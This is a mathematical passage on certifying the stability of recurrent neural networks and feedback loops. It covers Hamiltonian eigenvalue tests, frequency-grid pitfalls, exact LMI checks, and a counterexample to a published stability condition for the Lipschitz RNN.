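The circle criterion requires a Hermitian matrix to be positive definite at every frequency ω, but a computer can evaluate that matrix at only finitely many frequencies. The KYP lemma removes ω from the problem but requires a search for a matrix P. Another method takes less computation because it keeps ω and tracks only the signs of the Hermitian matrix's eigenvalues.

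### Sylvester's law

The inertia of a Hermitian matrix is the count of its positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. If T is invertible, then Sylvester's law of inertia states that H and T*HT have the same inertia. For example, let

H = [[2, 3], [3, 1]] and T = [[1, −3/2], [0, 1]].

Then T*HT is diagonal, with entries 2 and −7/2. The eigenvalues of H are about 4.54 and −1.54, so the congruence changed their values but not their signs.

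To prove the law, suppose H has p positive eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors span a p-dimensional space on which x*Hx > 0 for every nonzero x. Let K = T*HT and y = T⁻¹x. Then y*Ky = x*Hx, so K is also positive on a p-dimensional space. If K had fewer than p positive eigenvalues, its other eigenvectors would span a space of more than n − p dimensions on which y*Ky ≤ 0. The two spaces would then share a nonzero vector y, for which y*Ky would be both positive and at most zero. So K has at least p positive eigenvalues. Exchanging H and K shows that they have the same number of positive eigenvalues, and applying the argument to −H shows the same for negative eigenvalues.

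The matrix T above performs one step of Gaussian elimination. The diagonal entries that elimination produces are the pivots, and their signs give the inertia without any eigenvalue calculation. *Inertia laws and localization of real eigenvalues for generalized indefinite eigenvalue problems* (2017) describes counting the eigenvalues in an interval as a prominent use of this fact. The pivots of H − 4I are −2 and 3/2, so H has one eigenvalue below 4 and one above. The pivots of H − 5I are −3 and −1, so both eigenvalues lie below 5.

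### Removing the inverse from the frequency test

For a recurrent network with B = I, C = W and D = 0, the matrix in the circle criterion is

Φ(ω) = 2Λ − ΛW(iωI − A)⁻¹ − [ΛW(iωI − A)⁻¹]*.

Multiply it by iωI − A on the right and by the conjugate transpose of iωI − A on the left. Both inverses cancel, which leaves

2ω²Λ + iω[2(ΛA − AᵀΛ) + ΛW − WᵀΛ] + 2AᵀΛA + AᵀΛW + WᵀΛA.

By Sylvester's law, Φ(ω) is positive definite exactly when this matrix is. The new matrix has entries that are polynomials in ω of degree at most two, instead of the ratios of polynomials in Φ. For the one-neuron network the matrix is the number 2(ω² + 1 − w), so the condition is again w < 1.

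The norm-bound test for tanh or ReLU, I − G*G ≻ 0, becomes

ω²I + iω(A − Aᵀ) + AᵀA − WᵀW ≻ 0.

For the two-neuron network, this matrix is

[[ω² + 1 − w², −1.6(1 − iω)], [−1.6(1 + iω), ω² + 3.56 − w²]],

and its determinant is (ω² + 1 − w²)² − 2.56w². The test therefore holds at ω exactly when ω² > w² + 1.6|w| − 1.

Erichson and colleagues use the same congruence in their stability proof for activations with no upper slope bound. The congruence turns the Hermitian part of −G into AᵀW + WᵀA + iω(W − Wᵀ), which is independent of ω only when W is symmetric.

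When B is not square and invertible, the congruence needs a larger matrix. Write F = Λ(I − G), with output matrix C_F = −ΛC, and let R be the limit of F(iω) + F(iω)* as ω → ∞. Then consider

K(ω) = [[0, A − iωI, B], [Aᵀ + iωI, 0, C_Fᵀ], [Bᵀ, C_F, R]].

Eliminating the first two block rows of K(ω) is a congruence. It leaves a block-diagonal matrix made up of Φ(ω) and a block with n positive and n negative eigenvalues, where n is the number of states. So Φ(ω) is positive definite exactly when K(ω) has n negative eigenvalues and no zero eigenvalue. K is linear in ω and contains no inverse.

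### One good frequency and no crossing

The eigenvalues of a Hermitian matrix vary continuously with its entries. When A is Hurwitz, Φ(ω) varies continuously with ω, so its inertia can change only at a frequency where an eigenvalue reaches zero. If Φ is positive definite at one frequency and never singular, it is therefore positive definite at every frequency. Without feedthrough, Φ tends to 2Λ as ω goes to infinity, so it is positive definite at high enough frequencies.

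It remains to find the frequencies where Φ is singular. Suppose Φ(ω)u = 0 for some u ≠ 0, and define x = (iωI − A)⁻¹Bu and y = −(iωI + Aᵀ)⁻¹C_Fᵀu. Then

iωx = Ax + Bu,
iωy = −Aᵀy − C_Fᵀu,
0 = C_F x + Bᵀy + Ru.

If R is invertible, the last equation gives u = −R⁻¹(C_F x + Bᵀy). Substituting this into the other two makes (x, y) an eigenvector, with eigenvalue iω, of a fixed matrix N that does not depend on ω. For the sector [0, 1] with D = 0, R = 2Λ and

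N = [[A + ½BC, −½BΛ⁻¹Bᵀ], [½CᵀΛC, −(A + ½BC)ᵀ]].

The steps also work backwards. Suppose A is Hurwitz and N has an eigenvalue iω. The corresponding eigenvector yields a u with Φ(ω)u = 0. This u is nonzero, because u = 0 would make iω an eigenvalue of A or of −Aᵀ. So if A is Hurwitz, the circle criterion holds with the given Λ exactly when N has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis.

Matrices with this block structure are called Hamiltonian. For the one-neuron network with Λ = 1, N has rows (−1 + w/2, −1/2) and (w²/2, 1 − w/2), and its eigenvalues are ±√(1 − w). They are real for w < 1, meet at zero when w = 1, and become ±i√(w − 1) for w > 1. The imaginary parts ±√(w − 1) are the frequencies ω at which Re G(iω) = w/(1 + ω²) equals 1.

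The imaginary eigenvalues also show at which frequencies the circle criterion fails. For the third-order plant −k/(s + 1)³ with k = 5, they are about ±0.78i and ±1.34i, so the criterion fails for ω between 0.78 and 1.34. *A Perturbation Scheme for Passivity Verification and Enforcement of Parameterized Macromodels* (2017) uses imaginary eigenvalues in this way to find the frequency bands in which a circuit model violates passivity. The eigenvalues give at most 2n frequencies, counting both signs of ω, as *Optimal robustness of port-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) notes.

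To find the widest sector a loop tolerates, one can bisect on the sector's upper slope and test N at each step. *Global passive system approximation* (Knockaert, 2012) uses the same kind of bisection on a Hamiltonian matrix with one parameter to measure how far a system is from passive. For the third-order plant, 20 halvings of the interval from 0 to 8 locate the limit k = 4 to within 0.00001.

If R is singular, N does not exist, but K(ω) still does, and the frequencies at which K(ω) is singular can be found by solving a generalised eigenvalue problem. *Finding the nearest passive or non-passive system via Hamiltonian eigenvalue optimization* (2020) points to the control software library SLICOT, which implements both the test that uses N and the generalised one.

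The eigenvectors of N also give a Lyapunov matrix P = −YX⁻¹, where X and Y are the upper and lower halves of a matrix whose columns are n of the eigenvectors. For the one-neuron network at w = 1/2, the eigenvalue −0.71 gives P = 0.086 and the eigenvalue 0.71 gives P = 2.914. These are the two ends of the range of valid P found in the previous section. Mehrmann and Xu (2023), in *Eigenstructure perturbations for a class of Hamiltonian matrices*, use the general form of N to study the extreme solutions of the Riccati inequality. Both extremes satisfy the inequality with equality. When B = I, their average satisfies it strictly.

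### What a frequency grid misses

The simplest numerical test checks the eigenvalues of Φ at a list of frequencies, but it can give the wrong answer. In the two-neuron network with w = 0.5, the norm-bound test fails for |ω| below about 0.22. On a grid that starts at 0.25, the largest gain is 0.990, so the loop passes, even though the true peak is 1.040 at ω = 0. The Hamiltonian matrix for this test, [[A, I], [−w²I, −Aᵀ]], has eigenvalues ±1.245 and ±0.224i, and the imaginary pair shows the failure without a frequency grid.

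That network is stable, so the wrong answer does no harm. But the same grid would also wrongly pass the one-neuron network with w = 1.04 under the circle criterion, because Re G(0.25i) = 0.979. This network has three equilibria, at zero and at about ±0.33, so it is not globally stable.

Adding ω = 0 fixes both examples, but a grid can still miss a narrow peak between its points. Katsamaki and Rouillier (2026), in *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control*, sampled the gain of the lightly damped oscillator 1/(s² + 0.002s + 1) at 200 frequencies, spaced logarithmically from 0.01 to 100. The largest sample was 22, while the true peak is about 500, because neighbouring grid points are 4.7% apart and the resonance is only about 0.2% wide. Someone who trusted the grid would allow a controller more than 20 times the gain that the small-gain test permits. With no damping, the peak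 is infinite, but the same grid still gives a finite value.

### Turning a grid into a proof

A check on a grid of frequencies becomes a proof when combined with a bound on how much the response can change between neighbouring points and a separate argument for all frequencies beyond the last point.

If the smallest eigenvalue of −(A + Aᵀ)/2 is d > 0, then (iωI − A)⁻¹ has norm at most 1/d. The derivative of G(iω) is −iC(iωI − A)⁻²B, so the largest singular value of G changes by at most ‖C‖‖B‖/d² per unit of frequency. For the two-neuron network, d = 0.2, so the rate is at most 25|w|.

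For w = 0.4, the largest gain on a grid that includes zero is 0.832, which leaves a margin of 0.168. If the grid points are 0.03 apart, every frequency between them lies within 0.015 of a grid point, so its gain exceeds the gain at that point by at most 0.15. The bound ‖G(iω)‖ ≤ |w|/(|ω| − ‖A‖) holds when |ω| > ‖A‖ = 2.08 and is below 1 when |ω| > 2.48. Checking 85 points from 0 to 2.52 therefore proves the inequality at every frequency. Negative frequencies need no separate check, because G(−iω) is the complex conjugate of G(iω).

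The number of points needed rises quickly near the boundary. At w = 0.48 the test still holds, but the margin is only 0.0013, and the same bounds require about 12,000 points.

Smoother interpolation can reduce the count. *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) certifies power inverters, each of which must satisfy a positivity condition on its own frequency response. The method searches for a frequency-dependent multiplier by semidefinite programming, the optimisation method that solves LMIs. It approximates the responses by polynomials, and the approximation error bounds how far the tested matrix can be from the true one. A single polynomial over the whole frequency range needed a degree above 200 to come within 1%, and the multiplier alone would have had more than 1,600 unknowns. The algorithm splits the range wherever the fit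 is poor, and needed only 13 pieces, each of degree at most 10.

This is not yet a proof, because they check the error only at extra sample frequencies. They note that explicit bounds would require information about the poles and the size of the response, which may be missing when their method is applied to measured responses. For a neural network loop, A, B and C are known, so the bounds can be computed.

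Exact arithmetic avoids the mesh when the test reduces to one polynomial. *Passive spectral-admittance bounds and exact continuum certificates for multiresonator quantum-memory interfaces* (2026) proves an inequality over a whole frequency band from the signs of a polynomial at the two ends and the number of real roots between them. If the polynomial is positive at both ends and has no roots between them, it is positive throughout the band. Sturm's theorem gives the number of roots through a sequence of exact polynomial divisions.

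The third-order plant makes a small example. With x = ω², its circle criterion is

(1 + x)³ + k(1 − 3x) > 0 for all x ≥ 0.

For k = 3 the polynomial is x³ + 3x² − 6x + 4. The Sturm sequence consists of the polynomial, its derivative, and then the negative of each successive remainder. Up to positive factors, it is

x³ + 3x² − 6x + 4, x² + 2x − 2, x − 1, −1.

At x = 0 the signs are +, −, −, −, and as x → ∞ they are +, +, +, −. Each sequence has one sign change. The number of positive roots is the difference between the two counts, which is zero. The polynomial equals 4 at x = 0, so it is positive for every x ≥ 0. For general k the last entry has the sign of k − 4, so the method gives the limit k = 4 exactly.

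*Robust Strictly Positive Real Synthesis for Sixth-Order Interval Polynomial Families* (2026) divides the frequency axis into bands and an infinite high-frequency tail. On the tail, the tested expression is a polynomial in the distance beyond the last band edge. It has no negative coefficients, so it cannot become negative there. Modules in Lean, a proof-checking language, contain the algebraic identities.

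In some models, the form of the transfer function guarantees a nonnegative real part at every frequency. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Fractional Laplace Neural Operators*, uses sums of terms β/(s + r) with β ≥ 0 and r > 0. At s = iω, each term has real part βr/(r² + ω²) ≥ 0. He allows a frequency grid only as a diagnostic.

### Unknowns and cost

For a loop with n states and m neurons, the sector LMI has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns in P and m in Λ, and its matrix has n + m rows. A grid or a Hamiltonian test with a given Λ has no unknowns.

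The table gives rough operation counts for n = m. Standard dense algorithms take about 16n³ operations for one grid frequency and 80n³ for the eigenvalues of N. At every iteration, a general-purpose LMI solver factorises a system of equations with one row per unknown. This takes about q³/3 operations for q unknowns, plus the work of setting up the system.

| States and neurons | One grid frequency | Hamiltonian test | Unknowns in the LMI | One factorisation in the LMI solver |
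|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁴ | 65 | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁷ | 5,150 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 501,500 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The Hamiltonian test covers all frequencies with about as much computation as checking five grid points. The time to solve the LMI grows like n⁶, where n is the number of states, and at 1,000 states, storing the solver's system of equations alone would take two terabytes. The LMI is much easier to solve for a feedforward controller, because only the plant contributes states. With 4 states and 200 neurons, it has 210 unknowns.

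In return, the LMI allows a search over Λ and gives a P with a decay rate. In *Projection-Free Gradient Tracking Neurodynamic for Distributed Nonnegative Sparse Optimization*, Li, Guo and Meng (2026) write a continuous-time network that solves an optimisation problem as a Lur'e system with one positive-part activation per dual variable. They use one such inequality to certify a global rate of 0.27, within five percent of the rate that linearisation gives.

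The less computationally demanding tests can also be combined to search for Λ. An LMI on a few grid frequencies has only the m entries of Λ as unknowns. The Hamiltonian test then either confirms the result for all frequencies or returns the band where it fails, and we add a frequency from that band to the grid. For the two-neuron network with w = 0.9, suppose the grid initially contains only ω = 0.25. Any ratio λ₂/λ₁ above 19.6 passes there, so the search might choose 20. The Hamiltonian matrix for that ratio has eigenvalues ±0.247i, so the condition fails at frequencies below 0.247. Adding ω = 0 raises the required ratio to 51.84, the exact threshold, and the next Hamiltonian test finds no crossing.

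Near the boundary, rounding can make even the Hamiltonian test unreliable. When two eigenvalues of N meet on the imaginary axis, as they do for the third-order plant at k = 4, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ can move them by about 10⁻⁸, either along the axis or off it. A computed real part of 10⁻⁸ therefore doesn't show whether the eigenvalues are on the axis. Katsamaki and Rouillier compared two gain-computing routines on 272 systems and report a related failure. Both routines sometimes misclassified whether a pole lay on the imaginary axis, but they made opposite errors and never on the same system, so no choice of tolerance would have corrected both.

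Their own method computes the peak gain exactly, as the highest point on an algebraic curve, and returns two fractions that it lies between. On a laptop it takes about two minutes for a system of order 1,000 with one input and one output, and 80 seconds for a system of order 150 with four inputs and four outputs. For systems with thousands of states, they advise computing the peak gain numerically and then certifying the result.

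### Checking a computed P

An LMI solver stops when its constraints hold to within a tolerance, so its P and Λ may violate the inequality slightly. To correct for this, we can round them to simple fractions and check the rounded matrices exactly. The validity of this check doesn't depend on how the solver found P and Λ.

The check factors a symmetric matrix S as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal and contains the pivots of Gaussian elimination. Since L is invertible, S and D are congruent, so by Sylvester's law the signs of the pivots give the inertia of S. These signs are exact if the pivots are computed in fractions. S is positive definite exactly when every pivot is positive, so the check can stop at the first pivot that is zero or negative.

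Take the two-neuron network at w = 0.5 and suppose a solver returns Λ ≈ I and P with diagonal entries 0.2999987 and 1.5000021 and tiny off-diagonal ones. Rounding gives Λ = I and P = diag(3/10, 3/2), the solution from the previous section. Minus the LMI matrix is then

[[3/5, −12/25, −4/5, 0], [−12/25, 3, 0, −2], [−4/5, 0, 2, 0], [0, −2, 0, 2]],

and elimination gives the pivots 3/5, 327/125, 254/327 and 62/381. All are positive, so the LMI holds strictly, and P is visibly positive definite.

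Rounding is safe only if the solver's solution satisfies the LMI with some margin. Changing P by ΔP changes the LMI matrix by at most 2‖ΔP‖(‖A‖ + ‖B‖) in norm, and changing Λ by ΔΛ changes it by at most 2‖ΔΛ‖(‖C‖ + 1). The rounded matrices still satisfy the LMI if the sum of these bounds is smaller than the margin. The solver should therefore be asked for a matrix below −εI with a fixed ε > 0, not just a negative definite one. Activations with no upper slope bound lead to an equation such as PB = Cᵀ, which has no margin, so rounding generally breaks it.

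The check must also use the network's exact weights. A floating-point weight is stored as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the value 1.6 in the example cannot be stored exactly. A proof for 8/5 does not automatically hold for the nearest stored number. Katsamaki and Rouillier give a stable polynomial that becomes unstable when its coefficients are rounded to double precision.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot replace the exact check. They also test the polynomial (s² + as + 1)⁵ with a = 2⁻¹⁰, whose coefficients are exact in double precision. Every root has real part −2⁻¹¹, but the standard root-finding method returns one with a positive real part of about 0.00007.

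Exact fractions get longer with each elimination step. For a matrix with 200 rows and 50-bit entries, the last pivots involve integers of roughly 10,000 bits. Interval arithmetic instead replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, and either proves a sign or leaves it undecided. On the polynomial above, 53 bits of precision settled four of the ten signs that the stability test needs, 106 bits settled six and 212 bits settled all ten.

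Kharitenko (2026) gives an example of such a certificate in *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails*. His result depends on a numerical LMI solution for a discrete-time loop. To remove doubts about floating-point solvers, he prints the solution's two 8 × 8 matrices as integers divided by 100,000. These matrices satisfy the conditions exactly, and readers can check this without a solver.

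Certifying a solution of a Riccati equation takes more work than certifying a solution of an inequality. A small residual shows only that the computed matrix solves a nearby equation, so Katsamaki and Rouillier use a test that bounds second derivatives in n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, for n states, to prove that an exact solution lies close to the computed matrix. In their examples the test took 0.4 seconds for 10 states and 4 seconds for 14, but at 14 it no longer succeeded. A stability proof needs only a P that satisfies the strict inequality, not the exact solution.

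## Closed-form stability conditions for a recurrent network, and a check of their proof

A stability test is much easier to use when it reduces to a few inequalities on the weight matrices, with no frequencies to check and no P to search for. Erichson and colleagues proposed two such conditions in 2020 for their recurrent network

h' = Ah + σ(Wh + Ux + b),

which they call the Lipschitz RNN. They prove both conditions with the circle criterion, the KYP lemma and Sylvester's law, and write that to their knowledge nobody had applied the first two in the modern literature on recurrent networks. The first condition is correct. The second is correct when W is symmetric but false in general, and a network with three neurons is enough to refute it.

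### The two conditions

Write Aₛ = ½(A + Aᵀ) and Wₛ = ½(W + Wᵀ) for the symmetric parts of the two matrices, and σₘᵢₙ and σₘₐₓ for the smallest and largest singular values of a matrix. The theorem assumes that Aₛ is negative definite, that W is invertible, and that no chord of the activation σ is steeper than M. An equilibrium is then globally exponentially stable if either

- (a) σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) > Mσₘₐₓ(W), or
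- (b) σ never decreases, W + Wᵀ is negative definite and AᵀW + WᵀA is positive definite.

Since Aₛ is negative definite, σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) is the distance from zero to the nearest eigenvalue of Aₛ, so condition (a) compares the slowest decay rate of the linear part with the largest gain of the activation term. It is a small-gain condition, so it does not depend on the sign of the feedback.

Condition (b) depends on sign but not on size. If W satisfies it, so does 1,000W, because both matrices in (b) are proportional to W. The claim is that such a network settles no matter how strong its feedback is.

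In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, Aₛ has eigenvalues −1.8 and −0.2, and W = wI. For tanh or ReLU, (a) requires |w| < 0.2, and (b) holds for every negative w. The exact limit for the sector [0, 1] is w < 1, so the two conditions leave out most of the stable range of positive weights. Condition (a) is stricter than the ordinary small-gain test, which allows |w| < 0.48, because (a) replaces the peak gain of the linear part, 2.08|w|, with the cruder estimate σₘₐₓ(W)/σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) = 5|w|.

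### The proof of condition (a)

The proof first moves the equilibrium to zero. The shifted activations satisfy the norm bound |u| ≤ M|v|, so the circle criterion applies if

X(s) = (I + MG(s))(I − MG(s))⁻¹, with G(s) = W(sI − A)⁻¹,

is strictly positive real.

This takes a bound on G. For any unit vector x and any s with Re(s) ≥ 0,

|(sI − A)x| ≥ Re x*(sI − A)x = Re(s) − x*Aₛx ≥ σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ).

Erichson and colleagues cite the Fan–Hoffman inequality for this step. It follows that σₘₐₓ(G(s)) ≤ σₘₐₓ(W)/σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ), which is below 1/M by assumption. So I − MG(s) is invertible throughout the right half-plane and X has no poles there.

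By Sylvester's law, the congruence from the section on the circle criterion then shows that X + X* is positive definite exactly when I − Y is, where Y = M²G*G. The paper prints I + Y instead, which is positive definite for every network, so the printed step would prove stability without any assumption on the weights. This is a misprint, and the proof is valid with I − Y, because its next lines show that every eigenvalue of Y is below 1. At infinity X + X* tends to 2I, and the circle criterion applies.

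None of this machinery is necessary for (a). Take V = |h|², measured from the equilibrium. Then

V' = 2hᵀAₛh + 2hᵀu ≤ −2(σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) − Mσₘₐₓ(W))V.

This one line gives an explicit decay rate, σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) − Mσₘₐₓ(W), and does not require W to be invertible. It also holds for the difference between two trajectories with the same input, so condition (a) implies contraction for any time-varying input.

### Where the proof of condition (b) fails

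The proof of (b) has three steps. Erichson and colleagues first argue that F(s) = −G(s) = W(A − sI)⁻¹ is strictly positive real. The KYP lemma then gives P, L and U, and with V = hᵀPh they obtain

V' = −|Lh + Uu|² − εV − 2uᵀv.

Because σ never decreases, u and v have the same sign in every neuron, so uᵀv ≥ 0 and V falls exponentially. The last two steps are sound. (The appendix states the lemma for W(sI − A)⁻¹, but the sign used in the proof is the right one.)

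The error is in the first step. The congruence from the previous section reduces the positivity of F(iω) + F(iω)* to that of

B(ω) = AᵀW + WᵀA + iω(W − Wᵀ).

This matrix is Hermitian and complex, so its smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of x*B(ω)x over complex unit vectors x. Erichson and colleagues minimise xᵀB(ω)x over real vectors. For a real x, the term xᵀ(W − Wᵀ)x is zero, and they conclude that the smallest eigenvalue does not depend on ω. For x = p + iq, with p and q real, the last term of B(ω) instead contributes

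−2ωpᵀ(W − Wᵀ)q,

which can be negative and grows with ω. Whenever W is asymmetric, B(ω) therefore has a negative eigenvalue at high enough frequencies. A lemma in the same appendix, on the eigenvalues of A, does take the minimum over complex vectors.

The smallest example has A = −I and

W = [[−1, 2], [−2, −1]].

It meets every hypothesis, since W is invertible, W + Wᵀ = −2I and AᵀW + WᵀA = 2I. But the section on the KYP lemma showed that weights of this form fail, because one eigenvalue of F(iω) + F(iω)* is (2 − 4ω)/(1 + ω²), which is negative for every ω above 1/2. So F is not strictly positive real, and the KYP lemma gives no P.

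The proof also skips part of the condition at infinity. When F(∞) + F(∞)* is zero, as it is here, the paper's definition of strict positive realness requires the limit of ω²(F(iω) + F(iω)*) to be positive definite. Erichson and colleagues check only that F(∞) + F(∞)* is zero. The rest of the check would have exposed the problem, because for large ω

ω²(F(iω) + F(iω)*) ≈ WA + AᵀWᵀ + iω(W − Wᵀ),

which has a finite limit only if W is symmetric.

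For symmetric W, condition (b) stands, and P = −W gives a direct proof. With V = −hᵀWh,

V' = −hᵀ(AᵀW + WA)h − 2uᵀv,

and the first term is negative definite by assumption. This proof needs no bound on the slopes of σ from above. When A = −I, it gives V' ≤ −2V, so the state decays at rate 1, as fast as it would without any activations. Gokhale and colleagues also obtain this rate with P = −W. They extend the result to symmetric W whose largest eigenvalue α lies between 0 and 1, with slopes between 0 and 1, and prove that the rate is then 1 − α.

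The revised version of the Lipschitz RNN paper adds experimental results but still contains the faulty step. Three of its authors returned to the same network in a study of training with noise, *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). In it, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues compare two trajectories under the same input and the same noise. They note that their theorem reduces to condition (a) when the noise is zero. The theorem has no counterpart of (b).

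### A counterexample with three neurons

A faulty proof does not make a theorem false, and the two-neuron example above is in fact stable. With three neurons the conclusion itself can fail. Take ReLU activations and

A = [[−1, −1, 0], [1, −0.1, −1], [0, 1, −0.1]],
W = [[−4, 3, −1], [−3, −2, −4], [1, 4, −2]],

with the constant input Ux + b = (5.85, 6, −1).

The hypotheses are quick to verify. Aₛ is diagonal with entries −1, −0.1 and −0.1. W + Wᵀ is diagonal with entries −8, −4 and −4, and the determinant of W is −100. The remaining matrix is

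AᵀW + WᵀA = [[2, 0.3, −0.1], [0.3, 2.4, 1], [−0.1, 1, 8.4]].

It is positive definite because each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the magnitudes of the others in its row.

The network has an equilibrium at h* = (1.01, 0.1, 1), where the activations receive v* = (1.11, −1.23, −1.59). Neuron 1 is on and the other two are off. Small deviations therefore obey a linear equation whose matrix is A with the first row of W added to its first row:

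[[−5, 2, −1], [1, −0.1, −1], [0, 1, −0.1]].

Its characteristic polynomial is s³ + 5.2s² + 0.01s + 5.85. A cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients has all its roots in the left half-plane exactly when a₂a₁ > a₀. Here a₂a₁ is 0.052, which is less than 5.85. The eigenvalues are about −5.40 and 0.10 ± 1.04i, so deviations spiral outwards and grow by about 10% per unit of time. The equilibrium is locally unstable, so condition (b) is false as stated, even for a constant input.

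This happens because W damps the state only when all its rows act together. In hᵀWh, the off-diagonal entries of W cancel in pairs, such as 3 and −3. At this equilibrium only the first row acts, so no other entry cancels the 3, and neuron 1 amplifies an oscillation that A alone would slowly damp.

ReLU is used here for convenience. With tanh, one can choose the bias so that the inputs to the activations at the equilibrium are (0, −5, −5). The slopes there are 1, 0.0002 and 0.0002, so the eigenvalues are almost the same as with ReLU.

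A network of two neurons cannot fail in this way. Let D be the diagonal matrix of slopes at an equilibrium, so that small deviations obey h' = (A + DW)h. Under the hypotheses of (b), the diagonal entries of A and W are negative, so A + DW has a negative trace. Its determinant is det(AW⁻¹ + D) times det W, and both factors are positive for two neurons, so every equilibrium is locally stable.

### What remains true for asymmetric weights

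When A = −I and the input is constant, the conclusion of (b) holds for asymmetric W too, by a different proof. It uses the integral of the activations in place of a quadratic form. Let φᵢ be the activation of neuron i after the equilibrium has moved to zero, and let

V = Σ ∫₀^vᵢ φᵢ(r) dr.

Each term is nonnegative because φᵢ has the same sign as its argument. Since v' = Wh' = W(−h + u), the derivative is

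V' = uᵀv' = −uᵀv + uᵀWu.

Both terms are zero or negative. Since φᵢ never decreases, its integral from 0 to vᵢ is at most vᵢφᵢ(vᵢ), so V ≤ uᵀv. Write −ν for the largest eigenvalue of Wₛ, with ν > 0. Then V' ≤ −V − ν|u|², and multiplying by e^t and integrating gives

ν ∫₀^∞ e^t |u|² dt ≤ V(0).

The state obeys h' = −h + u, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this bound into

|h(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |h(0)| + e^(−t/2) √(V(0)/ν).

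Because V(0) is at most ½M|Wh(0)|², the equilibrium is globally exponentially stable with a rate of at least 1/2.

If the slopes of σ are at most 1, then uᵀv ≥ |u|², and the same V decreases whenever every eigenvalue of Wₛ is below 1. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (*RNNs of RNNs*, 2021) credit this weaker condition to a 1992 result by Matsuoka that gives a unique, globally asymptotically stable equilibrium for constant input.

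The argument does not extend to other choices of A, because in general V' = uᵀWAW⁻¹v + uᵀWu, and the first term need not be negative. The three-neuron network confirms this limitation.

For a general A and an asymmetric W, a bound on the slopes from above allows a simple replacement for (b). Suppose that the slopes of σ lie in [0, M]. The sector inequality uᵀ(Mv − u) ≥ 0 means that u lies within ½M|v| of the point ½Mv. Therefore

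hᵀu ≤ ½M hᵀWh + ½M|h||Wh|.

Let ν again be minus the largest eigenvalue of Wₛ, now of either sign. With V = |h|²,

V' ≤ −2[σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) − ½M(σₘₐₓ(W) − ν)]V.

So the loop is globally exponentially stable if M(σₘₐₓ(W) − ν) < 2σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ). Since σₘₐₓ(W) ≥ −ν, this condition holds whenever (a) does, and inhibitory feedback makes it easier to satisfy. Like (a), it implies contraction.

For A = −I and W = [[−1, 2], [−2, −1]] with tanh or ReLU, σₘₐₓ(W) = √5 and ν = 1, so the certified rate is 1 − ½(√5 − 1), or about 0.38. The LMI for the sector [0, 1] also certifies this network. With P = 3I and Λ = I its Riccati form is

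−6I + ½(3I + Wᵀ)(3I + W) = −2I.

The three-neuron network fails the replacement condition, as it must. There σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) = 0.1 and ν = 2, while σₘₐₓ(W) is above 5.

The table compares the conditions for slopes in [0, 1] on two families of networks.

| Condition | Two-neuron network, W = wI | A = −I, W = [[−1, c], [−c, −1]] |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | −0.2 < w < 0.2 | no c |
| (b), restricted to symmetric W | w < 0 | c = 0 |
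| σₘₐₓ(W) − ν < 2σₘᵢₙ(Aₛ) | w < 0.2 | −2.83 < c < 2.83 |
| Sector LMI with free P and Λ | w < 1 | −2.83 < c < 2.83 |

Kozachkov and colleagues derive five other closed-form conditions for networks with A = −I, but none covers the second family at c = 2. They require, for example, symmetric weights, triangular weights, or a diagonal P with WᵀPW ≺ P. The last condition cannot hold when the determinant of W exceeds 1 in magnitude, and here the determinant is 5. For asymmetric weights, the LMI is therefore worth running even when every closed-form condition fails.

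### Inputs that vary in time

When the input x varies, trajectories that receive the same input converge to each other under condition (a), and under condition (b) if W is symmetric. Under condition (b) with asymmetric W, they may separate even when every constant input leads to a stable equilibrium.

Take A = −I, ReLU activations and

W = [[−1, 10], [−10, −1]],

with a separate input to each neuron. By the integral argument, this network settles for every constant input. Now let the input vary so that v alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) every ln 2 units of time. Neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 off in one phase, and the reverse holds in the next. The state then moves back and forth between (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and the bounded input x = v − Wh produces exactly this motion.

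Let Δ be the difference between this trajectory and one that starts very close to it. While neuron 1 is on,

Δ₁' = −2Δ₁ + 10Δ₂, Δ₂' = −Δ₂,

and while neuron 2 is on,

Δ₁' = −Δ₁, Δ₂' = −10Δ₁ − 2Δ₂.

Solving over one phase each gives the matrices

[[1/4, 5/2], [0, 1/2]] and [[1/2, 0], [−5/2, 1/4]].

A full cycle multiplies Δ by the second matrix times the first. This product has trace −6 and determinant 1/64, so its eigenvalues are about −6.00 and −0.003. Each cycle takes 1.39 units of time and multiplies the size of the gap by about 6, until the gap is large enough to change which neurons are on.

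At every instant the two equations for Δ have the eigenvalues −1 and −2. The example therefore also shows that a network's stability is not guaranteed when its Jacobian has eigenvalues with negative real parts everywhere. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that several machine-learning papers state that this condition is sufficient, including the paper that introduced the antisymmetric RNN, a network with skew-symmetric weights that Erichson and colleagues use as a baseline.

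Kozachkov and colleagues call a matrix diagonally stable if some positive diagonal Λ gives it a negative definite symmetric part. They leave open whether diagonal stability of W − I is enough to make the network contracting when slopes lie in [0, 1]. They prove that no fixed matrix P can show this for W = [[0, −c], [c, 0]] with c ≥ 2, but their proof does not rule out a P that varies with the state. The switching example shows that diagonal stability is not enough if the input may vary freely. In that example W − I is diagonally stable with Λ = I, yet two trajectories under the same input move apart, so no P, fixed or varying, can show that the network is contracting.

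Kozachkov and colleagues prove that a diagonal stability condition implies contraction when the slopes change slowly enough along the trajectory. The example shows that some limit on how fast the slopes change is necessary.

### From the theorem to trainable weights

Erichson and colleagues do not enforce (a) or (b) during training. They build both A and W from unconstrained matrices by the formula

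S = (1 − β)(R + Rᵀ) + β(R − Rᵀ) − γI,

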